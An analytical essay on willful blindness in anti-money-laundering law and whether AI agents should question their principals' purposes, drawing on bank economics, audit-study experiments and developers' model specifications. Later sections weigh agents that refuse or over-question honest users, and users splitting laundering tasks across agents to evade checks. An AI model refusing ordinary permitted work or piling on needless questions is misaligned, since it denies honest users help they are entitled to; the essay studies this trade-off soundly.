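- Not asking: s × 0.1 × 0.05 × 10,000,000 = $50,000 × s

The bank therefore saves money by not asking unless *s* is above 0.44. If prosecutors always had to prove that somebody at the bank knew, *s* might be as low as 0.1, and the bank would save $17,000 on average by not asking. Under an offense like NatWest's, which requires no proof of knowledge, *s* is close to 1 and the bank saves $28,000 on average by asking, which is the economic case for a duty to inquire.

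| Change to the example | Ignorance pays unless *s* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| The inquiry costs nothing | 0.40 |
| The customer is worth half as much | 0.24 |
| The chance of a penalty doubles | 0.22 |
| The chance of crime is 1 percent | 0.80 |

Making the inquiry free would hardly encourage the bank to ask, because most of the expected cost of asking is the revenue it would lose if it found something. If the chance of crime is one in a thousand, asking costs $2,200 and not asking costs at most $500, so the bank won't ask however strict the law is. That seems right, since few people would want banks to interrogate every customer.

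The formula assumes that the bank cares only about its average costs and puts no value on preventing crime. It also assumes that the bank's questions always expose a guilty customer and never drive away an honest one, and that a bank that has asked never pays a penalty. Finally, it treats the bank as one person, although the branch manager who gets a bonus for the shop's deposits may have left before the shareholders pay the fine.

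### Do riskier customers get more questions?

The best evidence on what firms ask comes from researchers who posed as customers. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms that set up companies for clients, in 182 countries. The emails came from invented consultants who wanted a company, valued confidentiality, and asked what identity documents they would need. Under the international rules, the firms should have demanded proof of identity, because otherwise the police can't trace a company to its owner.

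The researchers assigned the emails to firms at random. In some, they posed as a low-risk customer, such as a consultant in Sweden. In others, they posed as someone who advised on government procurement in a country known for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, or as a citizen of a country associated with terrorism who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. In 48 percent of all replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of an official photo document, and in 22 percent it asked for no identification at all. One firm offered the supposed charity consultant an anonymous company "for an extra $25".

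Most of the US firms were in a separate sample. The results outside it were as follows, with the last two columns calculated from the researchers' counts:

| Customer | Firms that didn't reply | Replies that asked for certified identification | Replies that offered a company without any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 45% | 34% | 16% |
| Corruption risk | 54% | 33% | 19% |
| Terrorism risk | 58% | 37% | 13% |

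Firms demanded certified documents in response to a smaller share of the emails from customers who posed a corruption risk, mostly because they answered fewer of them. Findley and colleagues conclude that the risk made firms less likely to demand the documents, but among firms that replied, the share that did so was almost the same as for the Swede. That comparison is also imperfect, because the more careful firms may have been the ones that didn't reply. Still, risky customers who got an answer faced about the same questions as safe ones, although the rules call for more.

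To check whether silence was a polite way of turning down a suspicious customer, the researchers sent the firms that had never replied a harmless message asking only whether they were still in business. About nine in ten ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. But because the emails were assigned at random, the extra 13 percentage points of silence towards the charity consultant must have been a reaction to who he was.

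Strict enforcement seems to make firms question their customers. A customer would have to approach about 25 firms in tax havens before one offered an untraceable company, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. Several places that license and audit these firms had near-perfect records in the study. The United States did neither at the time, and only about 10 of the 1,722 firms in the American sample asked for certified documents. Enforcement was not randomly assigned across countries, so other differences between them might explain part of the gap.

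*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) found that the quality of a country's rules on paper poorly predicted how firms behaved. It compared firms' answers with the grades that FATF had given their countries' rules. Grades on two of the three relevant recommendations didn't predict firms' behavior, and grades on the third explained less than 4 percent of the variation. Reminding firms of the rules or of possible penalties also had little effect on their behavior outside the tax havens.

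These studies tested firms that sell companies. Banks have more to lose, so Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested them too in *Banking bad?* (2024). They set up about a dozen real shell companies and used them to send more than 15,000 emails asking some 5,000 banks for accounts. They varied the companies' links to corruption, terrorism and tax evasion, and the revenue the companies claimed. The riskier links made at most a slight difference to whether banks offered a company an account or properly identified its owners, and claimed revenue made no difference.

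The result for revenue doesn't fit the formula well. If banks weighed *R* against the risk of a penalty, they should have replied more warmly to companies with more money to deposit, or asked them fewer questions. Findley and colleagues suggest that banks mostly follow routines, which they call "organizational scripts". NatWest's failure to question a gold dealer it lost money on also looks more like habit than calculation. But somebody writes the routines and sets their budget, and the formula may describe that person's choices better than those of a clerk answering an email. TD Bank's executives, for example, didn't need to consider any particular customer when they decided to hold spending flat.

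These experiments also stop at the first exchange of emails. A bank that sends a risky company an application form might still reject it after seeing the documents, and a bank's response to a stranger's email is weak evidence of how it treats a long-standing customer whose deposits suddenly grow. The experiments don't show how much crime firms uncover when they do ask the questions.

### Looking away in the laboratory

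People also avoid facts that would make a selfish choice uncomfortable, so habit can't be the whole explanation. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang let students choose between taking $6 and leaving a stranger $1, or taking $5 and leaving the stranger $5. About three quarters chose the even split. Other students saw their own payoffs but not the stranger's, which were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. They could click a button to find out for free, but 44 percent didn't. When the hidden payoffs were the same as the original ones, only a little over a third of these students chose the even split.

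*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments of this type covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. Across these experiments, 40 percent of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when everyone received it. This pattern is consistent with people using ignorance as an excuse so they can still think well of themselves, although some participants may not have cared enough to click.

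The share of bankers who look away could be higher or lower than the 40 percent in these experiments. The participants were playing for small sums, and no rule required them to click. An account manager has a legal duty and perhaps a career to protect, which should make her more willing to look. But her inquiry also takes hours and might only produce a lie, and the victims of her customer's crimes are much further away than a stranger in the same experiment. The studies can't show which of these differences matters more, but they do show that some people who would act decently if they knew the facts will avoid the facts when they can.

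That suggests putting the facts in front of them. To reduce willful ignorance, Vu recommends making the ethical option the default. A bank's software could show the phone shop's forecast beside every deposit and send the shopkeeper a standard request for an explanation unless an analyst canceled it. An analyst who wanted to stay ignorant would then have to cancel the request, which is a deliberate action even on the strictest reading of *Global-Tech*, and the system would record who did it.

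### The burden on honest customers

In the example above, nine of every ten customers the bank questions are honest, and the bank spends $20,000 on inquiries for each criminal it finds. If each honest customer needs five hours to find and explain old invoices, those nine customers lose 45 hours in total, which the bank's calculation leaves out. If the chance of crime is 1 percent, the bank questions 99 honest customers for each criminal and spends $200,000 on inquiries.

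This is a strong objection to questioning every customer but a weak one to questioning those who show real red flags, because they are more likely to be involved in crime. A bank can reduce the burden further by reading its own file before it writes to anyone. An honest shopkeeper may also prefer to be asked about his new premises, because the bank might otherwise report him or close his account.

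Some honest people will always look riskier than others, though. The charity consultant in the email experiment was suspicious only because of his nationality, his employers and a wish for privacy that the Swede shared. Most real people like him have nothing to do with terrorism. Findley and colleagues could count it as caution when firms stopped replying to him, but a real Lebanese consultant would have found it harder to do business. Asking a customer what he does is fairer than judging him by where he comes from, provided that the bank takes the answer into account.

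### Criminals with good answers

A professional launderer expects questions and has invoices ready, and an accomplice can print more if the bank asks for them. Questioning may therefore mainly catch amateurs and inconvenience everyone else.

Even an answer that a launderer has prepared in advance gives the bank something to check. An invoice, for example, names a supplier, who has an address, a tax record and perhaps an account at another bank. The more detail the launderer provides, the more he has to keep consistent over the years. A false answer is also useful evidence later, since it is hard for someone who forged an invoice to claim an innocent misunderstanding. It is much less clear how often questioning exposes prepared answers, because those that go undetected cannot be counted.

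A worse problem under this formula is that a bank can benefit from asking weak questions. Suppose half of the guilty customers talk their way past the analyst, and the bank is still protected from any penalty because it asked. The expected loss of revenue falls from $20,000 to $10,000, so asking costs $12,000 instead of $22,000. If every guilty customer gets through, asking costs only the $2,000 for the inquiry. A bank that cares only about money would therefore do best with questions that satisfy the examiner but never catch anyone.

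The law therefore has to do more than require banks to ask questions. If a bank that accepts a bad answer is as legally exposed as one that never asked, banks have less reason to ask weak questions. Singapore's warning that collecting documents is not the end of the process and the British requirement to take "adequate measures" are both steps in this direction.

### Reports that banks file to protect themselves

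A bank that fears fines can also avoid judging its customers' answers by reporting nearly everyone. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how heavy fines can cause this. In the model, a bank monitors transactions and gets an imperfect signal about whether each one is money laundering. It can tell the government only that a transaction is suspicious, not how suspicious. The government fines the bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but never for reporting an innocent one.

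Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 80 percent of the time. It correctly flags 80 of the 100 laundering transactions and wrongly flags 180 of the 900 legitimate ones. If the bank reports only those 260, about 31 percent of its reports concern laundering, and the police can focus on the more suspicious transactions. If it reports all 1,000, the figure falls to 10 percent, which is no better than picking transactions at random.

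Whether the bank reports everything depends on the fine. Of the 740 transactions without a warning, 20 are laundering, or 2.7 percent. Suppose that a report costs $500 and that the government would discover 5 percent of the laundering that nobody reports. The bank will report even the transactions that look innocent if the fine is above:

500 / (0.027 × 0.05) ≈ $370,000

The fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $200 per transaction, the bank won't monitor unless the fine is at least $82,500. The bank does what the government wants only when the fine is between that amount and the point where it becomes too high, so a government that keeps raising fines may eventually learn less.

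Takáts found some support for the model in American figures. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while fines rose steeply. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, and FinCEN was complaining about defensive filing. These figures are consistent with the model but don't prove it, because prosecutions can fall for many reasons, including a change in prosecutors' priorities. He proposed lower fines, a period free of fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report, which would make a bank think before filing.

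Two studies of Italy reach different conclusions. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks that were not. Inspected banks later filed more suspicious transaction reports, especially if the authorities followed up with a reprimand, a sanction or some other measure. High-quality reports increased too, which suggests that the banks were not just filing poor reports to protect themselves.

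dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied the years after Italy gave banks more discretion over what to report, from 2009 to 2012. They conclude that Italian bankers probably did over-report, and that the system sacrificed accuracy in order to deter criminals. They inferred the number of missed crimes from a theoretical model, because nobody can observe it directly.

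Both could be right, since a country's banks can report too much in general while an inspection makes a particular bank report better. The inspection study is the better evidence on whether pressure from supervisors ruins reports, because it compares banks that faced the pressure with banks that didn't. However, Bank of Italy staff wrote the study, and the Bank carries out many of the inspections. The measures in the study were also often much milder than the fines in Takáts's model, so it doesn't rule out excessive reporting by banks that fear a penalty of hundreds of millions.

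Better questions also reduce defensive reporting, because a bank with good reason to believe a customer's answers has less need to protect itself by filing a report. If asking customers raises the accuracy of the bank's signal from 80 to 90 percent, only about 1.2 percent of the transactions without a warning are laundering, and the fine at which the bank starts reporting every transaction rises from $370,000 to $820,000.

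Recent American figures show that reports can be useful in large numbers. In September 2026 FinCEN used more than 33,000 reports from about 1,300 institutions to link nearly $13 billion to suspected cryptocurrency investment scams run by overseas criminal groups, according to *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports* (Greig, 2026). Each institution typically saw only one stage of a scam, so investigators learned more from the combined reports than any bank could have learned by questioning its own customer. The $13 billion is the amount of suspicious money the reports described, and the figures don't show how much was recovered or how many reports involved questioning anyone.

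The number of reports is a poor measure of what banks contribute. In *Fincen data shows how banks spot human smuggling*, Pape (2026) reported in August that banks and similar institutions filed about 3 percent of the reports in FinCEN's data on human smuggling but accounted for 61 percent of the money, roughly $3 billion. A supervisor who rewarded banks for filing more reports would be encouraging the wrong thing.

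### Closing the account instead

A bank that doesn't want to question a customer or take a risk can drop the customer. In the email experiment, the threat of enforcement apparently led firms to avoid the customer without questioning him more. When the consultant mentioned that the US tax authority enforces disclosure rules, the share of American firms that offered him a company without identification fell from 11.1 to 7.6 percent. The share that didn't reply rose from 73 to 80 percent, while the share that asked for certified documents stayed at 0.4 percent.

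The formula shows which customers are most likely to have their accounts closed without being asked anything. Closing an account costs the bank all the revenue from it, *R*, whether or not the customer is guilty. Asking costs *c* + *qR*. Closing is therefore cheaper when *R* is less than *c* / (1 − *q*), which is about $2,200 in the example. A bank would never close a $200,000 account without asking, although it might be tempted to ignore what it sees there. But asking about a market trader who brings in $1,000 costs $2,100, so it is cheaper to close his account, even though nine out of ten traders like him are honest.

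Closing the account does little about the tenth customer, either. He can open another one elsewhere, and unless the first bank files a report, the next bank and the police have to start from nothing. Supervisors could discourage such closures by asking banks to show that they first gave the customer a chance to explain, unless asking him would tip off a suspect.

Cheaper inquiries would help here too, though they make little difference to how a bank treats its most valuable customers. If a short form and a phone call cut the cost of an inquiry from $2,000 to $200, only customers worth less than about $220 would be cheaper to drop than to question. The market trader would get a phone call instead of a letter closing his account.

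## Whether AI agents should have to question their principals

An AI agent takes actions, such as sending messages or making payments, for a principal, the person or organization whose instructions it follows. Questioning the principal could cost far less than the $200 that a bank might spend on a short form and a phone call. A bank's analyst has to write to the shopkeeper and wait for a reply, but an agent is usually already in a conversation with the person who knows what the task is for.

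Suppose a user tells an agent: "Register four companies, open a bank account for each, and split the money I receive among them." She may be a consultant who also rents out two flats, sells an online course and trades in old furniture, and her accountant may have told her that she would pay less tax if each business had its own company. Or she may be collecting money from the victims of an investment scam, in which case the agent would fill in the same forms but would be layering the money for her to hide its source.

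### Three possible rules

The mildest rule would forbid an agent to ignore its suspicions. If the agent has concluded from the conversation that the money probably comes from a scam, it could not carry on as though it hadn't, or avoid opening a file because of what the file might show. This rule would apply the law of willful blindness to software, and it would require nothing of an agent that has no suspicions.

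A red-flag rule would require the agent to ask questions when it sees signs of crime. If the user adds that no transfer may exceed $9,500 and that her name must not appear on any form, the agent would have to find out why before continuing. Banks have a similar duty when a deposit is unusual for the customer.

A purpose rule would require the agent to ask the reason for every task of a certain kind, such as forming a company, before starting it, even if the request looks innocent. Banks do this when they open accounts.

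| What the agent sees | Rule against pretending | Red-flag rule | Purpose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare request | Go ahead | Go ahead | Ask what the companies are for |
| A $9,500 limit and no name on the forms | Go ahead, unless it already thinks crime highly probable | Ask why | Ask why |
| A remark that the payers think they are buying shares in a fund that doesn't exist | Stop | Stop | Stop |

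The rule against pretending gives developers a reason to build agents that notice very little, the same weakness that willful blindness has in banking. The red-flag rule depends on who writes the list of flags. Some people would include four new companies and a divided income, and the rule would then require the agent to ask a question in the first row too.

### What the law requires today

Current law puts none of these duties on the agent itself. Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that the law treats AI as software or property, with no legal personality and no capacity for a guilty mind. An agent that divides scam money among four accounts therefore can't be willfully blind in the legal sense.

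Developers have no general duty to make their agents ask about a user's purpose, though a developer could acquire one through its line of business. The British Money Laundering Regulations cover banks and firms whose business includes forming companies for others. A firm that sold a company-formation agent in Britain might therefore have to find out who its customers are and what they want. It is much less clear that the regulations cover the maker of a general-purpose agent that fills in the same forms.

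A user has no duty to explain herself to her own software. She commits a crime if she launders money through it, just as she would by using an unsuspecting clerk. People who use agents can also be willfully blind. Suppose a bookkeeper runs an agent for a client, thinks the client's money is very probably criminal, and tells the agent never to show him the payers' names. He is in much the same position as the account manager who deleted her email.

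Krook worries most about cases in which nobody is clearly responsible, including one where the user is anonymous and their intent is unknown. The paper proposes strict liability for users, and for people whom agents hire, where the risk is common knowledge. It also proposes offenses for knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards, and strict liability for developers for public harm and systemic risks. None of these proposals creates a duty to ask, but strict liability would stop ignorance from working as an excuse. In the banking example, removing that excuse made asking a better choice than not asking.

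### What legal scholars have proposed

O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design agents to refuse to break the law even when their principals order them to. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". They also think the law could give AI agents duties without giving them rights or legal personality.

How a law-following agent would handle the four companies depends on which law it follows. Under the American laundering statutes, a human helper must refuse if she knows the money is criminal or is willfully blind to that fact, so an agent held to the same standard would need little more than the rule against pretending. An agent held to the British rules for company-formation firms would have to ask everybody. The proposal therefore doesn't settle which of the three rules to choose.

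Applying the laundering statutes to software also requires defining what it means for software to know or intend something. Hal Ashton's *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2022) adapts several legal kinds of intent into tests for algorithms. A result might be the algorithm's aim, a means to that aim, or a side effect practically certain to follow. Splitting the payments is the agent's means of finishing its task. Hiding their source would be at most a side effect, and an agent that has never asked about the payments has little basis for thinking that side effect certain, so a test of intent alone would clear it for not asking.

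*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines the question through agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, and asks whether, when and how often the agent must seek the user's consent. Under agency law, human agents must generally act on a reasonable interpretation of what the principal wants, which usually means asking if the instructions are unclear and the principal can be reached.

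This kind of clarifying question protects the user, whereas the questions in bank due diligence protect other people from the customer. An agent that asks our user which payments should go to which company will carry out her wishes more accurately, even if she is a launderer. One question can sometimes serve both purposes, but the only reason agency law gives for asking is to protect the user.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think it is a mistake to apply agency law directly to what is fundamentally software. They use agency law to identify harms to avoid, then look for engineering solutions, including controls in the interfaces programs use to interact. For instance, a bank could design its interface so that no agent can open a company account without naming the owner. This would work regardless of what the agent's developer had decided. But the bank would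 learn only about that account, and the agent could still open others elsewhere.

Desai and Riedl also want developers to train AI agents in the duty of loyalty that human agents owe their principals, which they find missing from current computer science. Loyalty complicates a duty to inquire, since a loyal agent might hesitate to question the person it works for. Lawyers also owe loyalty, and their profession has had to reconcile the two duties.

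### What the developers' own documents say

OpenAI publishes its intentions for its models in the Model Spec. The defaults in the first version, from May 2024, included assuming the best intentions and asking clarifying questions when necessary. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask "as appropriate".

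OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions so they can use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old one and reports that the model should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and check with a user who might not endorse her own request on reflection. OpenAI also warns in the new text against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

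Most of this guidance concerns misunderstanding. It tells the agent to ask our user how to divide the money, but says less about what to do if the agent understands her perfectly and doesn't know whether she is a criminal. The document still lists harmful instructions from users as a risk.

The Model Spec also lets users override some principles but not others. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI moved the principle on controlling and communicating side effects into the group that users can override. If users can override the guidance on clarification too, a launderer could tell the agent not to ask her questions.

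*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, plays a similar role for them. The January 2026 text asks Claude to imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the response that would be best across all of them. It treats assuming bad intent on thin evidence as a fault, but clear signs of ill intent as a reason to withhold help that Claude would otherwise give.

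If a thousand people sent the bare request about the four companies, most would probably have an ordinary reason, which favors helping. But they would not all give the same answer if the agent asked for their reason, so there can also be a case for asking.

Claude's constitution does not let Claude quietly do a bad job for a user it distrusts. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage saying that Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, though it need not give its reasons for declining. An agent could therefore refuse to set up the transfers and tell our user so without giving a reason.

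These passages come closest to a red-flag rule that relies on the model's judgment instead of a list of flags. They are company policies that either developer can change, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior might not always match the document.

### The lawyer who forms companies

Many people who want to form four companies still ask a lawyer. American lawyers follow rules based on an American Bar Association model. One rule forbids them to help with conduct they know is criminal or fraudulent, and the association's *Formal Opinion 491* (2020) explains when that rule requires them to ask questions in work outside litigation.

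A lawyer must inquire if the facts she knows make it highly probable that the client wants her help with a crime or fraud. If she consciously and deliberately fails to ask, the rule treats her as if she knew. American courts have left some doubt about whether a banker who merely doesn't ask has taken a deliberate action, but the opinion leaves very little doubt for lawyers. The opinion also rejects "a freestanding, blanket obligation to scrutinize every client".

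Lawyers often have to ask well before that point simply because they can't do competent work without knowing what the client is trying to achieve. Likewise, the agent in our example can't split the money without knowing how to divide it. The consultant can explain that rent goes to one company and course fees to another, but somebody who only wants to keep the sums small has no such reason for dividing the money. So the question the agent has to ask to do the task is also the one most likely to distinguish the two users.

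In the opinion's hypothetical cases, the need for inquiry depends heavily on how well the lawyer knows the client. If a longtime client in rural North Dakota wants a company set up to buy a ranch, the lawyer should not need to make any special inquiry into whether the deal is legitimate. The lawyer does need to inquire if the same request comes from a stranger who says he has just won millions in Las Vegas. Inquiry is also needed when a New Yorker asks a lawyer in rural Georgia to create a series of companies for apparently unrelated farm purchases and plans to wire the money into the law firm's account over time, even though his explanation, that he wants to avoid setting off land speculation, could be true.

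If a client refuses to answer, the lawyer must decline the work or withdraw. If he promises an answer and doesn't deliver, she must press him, and withdraw if he still doesn't answer. Client and lawyer can't agree to leave the legality of the transaction out of the inquiry, so she may not accept an instruction not to ask about it. But after a reasonable inquiry, she may ordinarily believe an otherwise trustworthy client even if some doubt remains, and she can't be disciplined on the basis of hindsight alone.

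*How To Combat Money Laundering* (Kewalramani and Kwon, 2020) describes three New York lawyers who failed to inquire when they should have. One agreed to take delivery of a large amount of cash and wire it to various accounts for a $25,000 fee, although he thought he "was breaking some law somewhere". The cash was drug money, and the court suspended him for three years. Another told a supposed agent of a West African minister that he needed to make some inquiries, then advised him on how to bring the money into the United States before making any. An AI agent could easily make the same mistake by asking its principal a question and continuing to work before it got an answer. It could reasonably draft company forms while it waits, but it shouldn't move any money.

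In August 2023 the bar association moved towards a broader duty by amending its model rules so that a lawyer must "inquire into and assess the facts and circumstances of each representation". The D.C. Bar Rules of Professional Conduct Review Committee's *Final Report for Public Comment* (2026) counts six states that have adopted similar changes. The committee recommended only new guidance because it thought lawyers already had the duty. It would require no inquiry for routine estate planning but would require one for clients linked to a sanctioned regime. Thus even a rule that covers "each representation" leads to close questioning of only a few clients and light questioning of the rest.

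The comparison with lawyers fails partly because of confidentiality. A client can usually speak freely because the lawyer must keep the client's secrets, and the bar's rules don't require lawyers to report mere suspicions to the authorities. What the user tells an agent is stored on a company's servers, generally without that protection. A lawyer can also lose her license, and she knows most of her clients better than a developer could know its millions of users.

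### Why an agent should ask

An AI agent can ask a question with almost no effort, so it has less reason than a bank to turn people away without asking. A bank may close a small account without questioning the customer because an inquiry would cost more than the account is worth. That reason doesn't apply to a developer whose users pay, say, $20 a month, since its agent can ask in one line. If the agent doesn't ask, it will often refuse an honest user instead, and most people who want to register four companies would rather explain why than be refused.

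An AI developer also has less to lose than a bank if the answer is bad, because one subscription is worth much less than a $200,000 customer. But a developer might still fear that a reputation for nosiness would drive many users to a rival.

An answer also creates a record. If the user says the money is rent and course fees, and investigators later find that it came from scam victims, she will struggle to claim that the agent devised the scheme or that she misunderstood what it was doing. The record can also protect an honest user. When one of her banks asks why a new furniture company is receiving transfers, she can show what she told the agent in March.

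The best argument for requiring agents to question their principals is that a user can divide a task until no part of it looks suspicious. She could have one agent register the companies, a second open the accounts and a third schedule the transfers. She could also have an agent hire people. Krook describes a platform, RentAHuman, where agents offer people money for errands, such as meeting a man outside a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. Someone hired to collect the furniture company's mail would know as little about the scheme as the teller at the phone shop's bank knew about the police letter.

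Requiring each agent to react to red flags does little here, because each sees only a harmless fragment of the task. If one agent asked at the start what the whole task was for, it could pass the answer along with every piece of work it delegated, and the other agents could check their own parts against it. An agent told that the companies hold rent could notice the mismatch when strangers in thirty countries started paying in. Mowshowitz reports that the new Model Spec also forbids the model from delegating to get around a restriction. But that rule binds only a model that knows about the restriction.

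The agent's questions may still be needed even though the four companies' banks will ask their own. If the user chooses a different bank for each company, each bank will hear about only one of them, and the agent that set up all four companies will be the only party besides her that has seen the whole structure.

This works only while the user stays with one agent or one developer. A careful criminal would split the work among several and give each a limited, unremarkable answer. A rule requiring agents to ask about purpose would still make her invent a story for each one, but that is only a little harder than saying nothing.

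### Why asking may achieve little

An AI agent often can't check its user's answers. An honest consultant and a careful money launderer would both say, "My accountant suggested it." A bank has already seen its customer's passport and can order a land registry extract or call a law firm if it doubts an answer, whereas an agent may know its user only by an email address and a payment card.

Users who lie to an agent also risk very little. Someone who gives a bank a forged invoice takes a real risk, because the bank knows his name and may report him. A user whose story fails can start a new conversation and tell a better one. In the shell-company experiment, a customer needed about 25 attempts to get an untraceable company in a tax haven. With an agent, that many attempts might take an afternoon, and the user would learn from each refusal what not to say.

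The burden of questioning falls mostly on honest users. Our consultant may not mind mentioning her rent and her online course. Another woman may want separate companies because she is preparing to leave a violent husband who reads her email, and a third may be planning a business that she hasn't told her employer about. Both have lawful purposes and good reasons to keep them out of a log that a court, a hacker or a relative might read. A bank's questions intrude in the same way, but people expect them from a bank and usually face them only a few times in their lives, while an agent that handles someone's affairs all day could ask hundreds.

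If an agent questioned its users constantly, they would stop thinking about their answers. They would keep a stock sentence about tax planning and paste it in, or have another program supply it. The agent's developer could then cite thousands of identical explanations as evidence of diligence. At NatWest, an untested explanation for the gold dealer's cash did more harm than having none, because it let investigators close the alerts.

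These objections are strong against the purpose rule, under which nearly every question goes to an honest person. They are weaker against the red-flag rule, where the user has already said or done something that needs explaining. They barely apply to the rule against pretending, since it doesn't require an agent to ask anything if it hasn't noticed anything.

### Asking fewer and better questions

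One reply is to vet people once, in advance, instead of questioning them about each request. OpenAI does this for computer security work, where the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) announced in August that its Daybreak program offers approved defenders two levels of access for explicitly authorized engagements. A developer could likewise verify accountants, lawyers and licensed company-formation firms, then let their AI agents register companies without an explanation for each one.

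Verification would spare professionals most of the routine questions, and a verified user who lies would risk her reputation and her license. But verification establishes who somebody is, and the doubt here is about what the four companies are for. The New York lawyer who agreed to move drug money would have passed any check of his credentials. Verification also wouldn't help our consultant, who has no license and wants to do this once. If developers reserved company formation for verified users, she would have to hire somebody, and that requirement would be hardest on the people least able to pay.

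A second reply is that the agent should check the information it already has before it asks. If the user has given it access to her email, it may find a letter from the accountant recommending a company for each business. The letter is better evidence than a new answer from the user, because the accountant wrote it months before anyone asked. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. An agent with a long memory could also treat its user as the North Dakota lawyer treats her old client, and ask questions only when a request doesn't fit what it knows about the user.

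But the user controls most of this context and could plant a letter from an accountant who doesn't exist. Privacy is a more serious worry, because an agent that reads through somebody's correspondence for signs of crime intrudes more than one that asks a polite question. A fair limit would be for the agent to consult only the material that its task requires it to open. For the four companies, this includes the incoming payments, since the agent can't divide them without seeing them.

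The rule against pretending also matters once an agent looks at the payments. If it then skips the payers' messages about their "investment", it is avoiding something it could read in a second. Perrier's measure scores how quickly and reliably an organization could establish a fact, and by that measure the developer would already be close to knowing what the messages say.

The most promising reply is that an agent should ask only when the answer could change what it does. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 people who send the bare request are launderers. The agent asks all 1,000 how it should decide which payments go to which company. 95 percent of the honest users and 60 percent of the launderers answer satisfactorily, and the agent turns the rest away.

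| | Honest users | Launderers |
|---|---|---|
| Send the request | 980 | 20 |
| Give a satisfactory answer | 931 | 12 |
| Don't | 49 | 8 |

Suppose also that helping one launderer does as much harm as helping 20 honest users does good. The balance, measured in honest users helped, is then:

- Helping everyone without asking: 980 − 20 × 20 = 580
- Helping those who answer well: 931 − 12 × 20 = 691

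Asking the question does as much good as helping 111 honest users, which is about a ninth of the value of the task for each person who has to answer it. One sentence about rent and course fees is a much smaller burden than that, but a demand for three years of tax returns is probably a larger one.

The result depends heavily on how well launderers lie. If 88 percent of them had a satisfactory answer, the question would stop only two or three, which wouldn't make up for turning away 49 honest users, even if asking were no burden. The result also depends on how common launderers are. If only one person in a thousand were a launderer, a bad answer would nearly always come from an honest user who had expressed herself badly. The agent ought to help her anyway, so it would have no reason to ask. This rules out a purpose rule for most of what agents do and leaves it plausible only for a few kinds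 of task that attract criminals.

A question can also be useless because the risk is too high. Suppose that among people who insist on the $9,500 limit and on keeping their names off the forms, 300 in 1,000 are launderers. If the agent helped everyone with a good story, it would help 665 honest users and 180 launderers, for a balance of 665 − 180 × 20 = −2,935. The agent should therefore refuse even those with a good story, so it has no reason to ask for one.

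The agent could ask for something harder to fake, such as a letter it can confirm with the accountant's firm. If 80 percent of the honest users could produce one but only 5 percent of the launderers could, the balance would be 560 − 15 × 20 = 260, and the agent should help users who have the letter. A red-flag rule that accepts any plausible explanation would therefore fail in the cases it exists for. The agent has to ask for better evidence as the risk rises, as a bank does when it checks a shopkeeper's explanation with his landlord.

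The agent also doesn't have to turn away any of the 49 honest users in the first example after one bad answer. Some will have misread the question, and others won't know why their accountant wanted four companies. Most would probably pass if the agent asked a second question or gave them time to call the accountant.

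## What tests show about AI models that ask about intent

The percentages in the example of the four companies were guesses that 95 percent of honest users and 60 percent of launderers could answer the agent's question. Tests of real models show how often models ask and what they do with the reply, but they can't replace those guesses.

An agent asks well if it asks when the answer could change what it does, doesn't ask otherwise, and acts correctly on the reply. A test that measures only one of these is easy to pass. An agent can avoid missing necessary questions by always asking, or avoid unnecessary ones by never asking.

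### Misses and false alarms

An agent that should have asked but didn't has made a miss. If it asks when it had no need to, that is a false alarm. Suppose a developer tests an agent on 100 requests that call for a question and 100 that don't, then tries two ways of improving it:

| Version | Needed questions asked | Needless questions asked | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 10 | 1.3 |
| More cautious | 82 | 36 | 1.3 |
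| Better at telling requests apart | 82 | 10 | 2.2 |

Both new versions have 18 misses, so a test that counted only misses would rate them equally. But the cautious version has merely become readier to ask everyone. The last column, a measure from signal detection theory, separates the two kinds of change:

d′ = z(share of needed questions asked) − z(share of needless questions asked)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 82 percent becomes 0.92 and 10 percent becomes −1.28. An agent that can't tell the requests apart scores 0, no matter how often it asks.

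Caution alone can still be worthwhile if failing to ask a needed question does much more harm than asking a needless one. But when few requests warrant a question, it leads to many needless ones. If only 20 of 1,000 requests do, the cautious version asks roughly 22 needless questions for each needed one, and the more discerning version asks roughly six.

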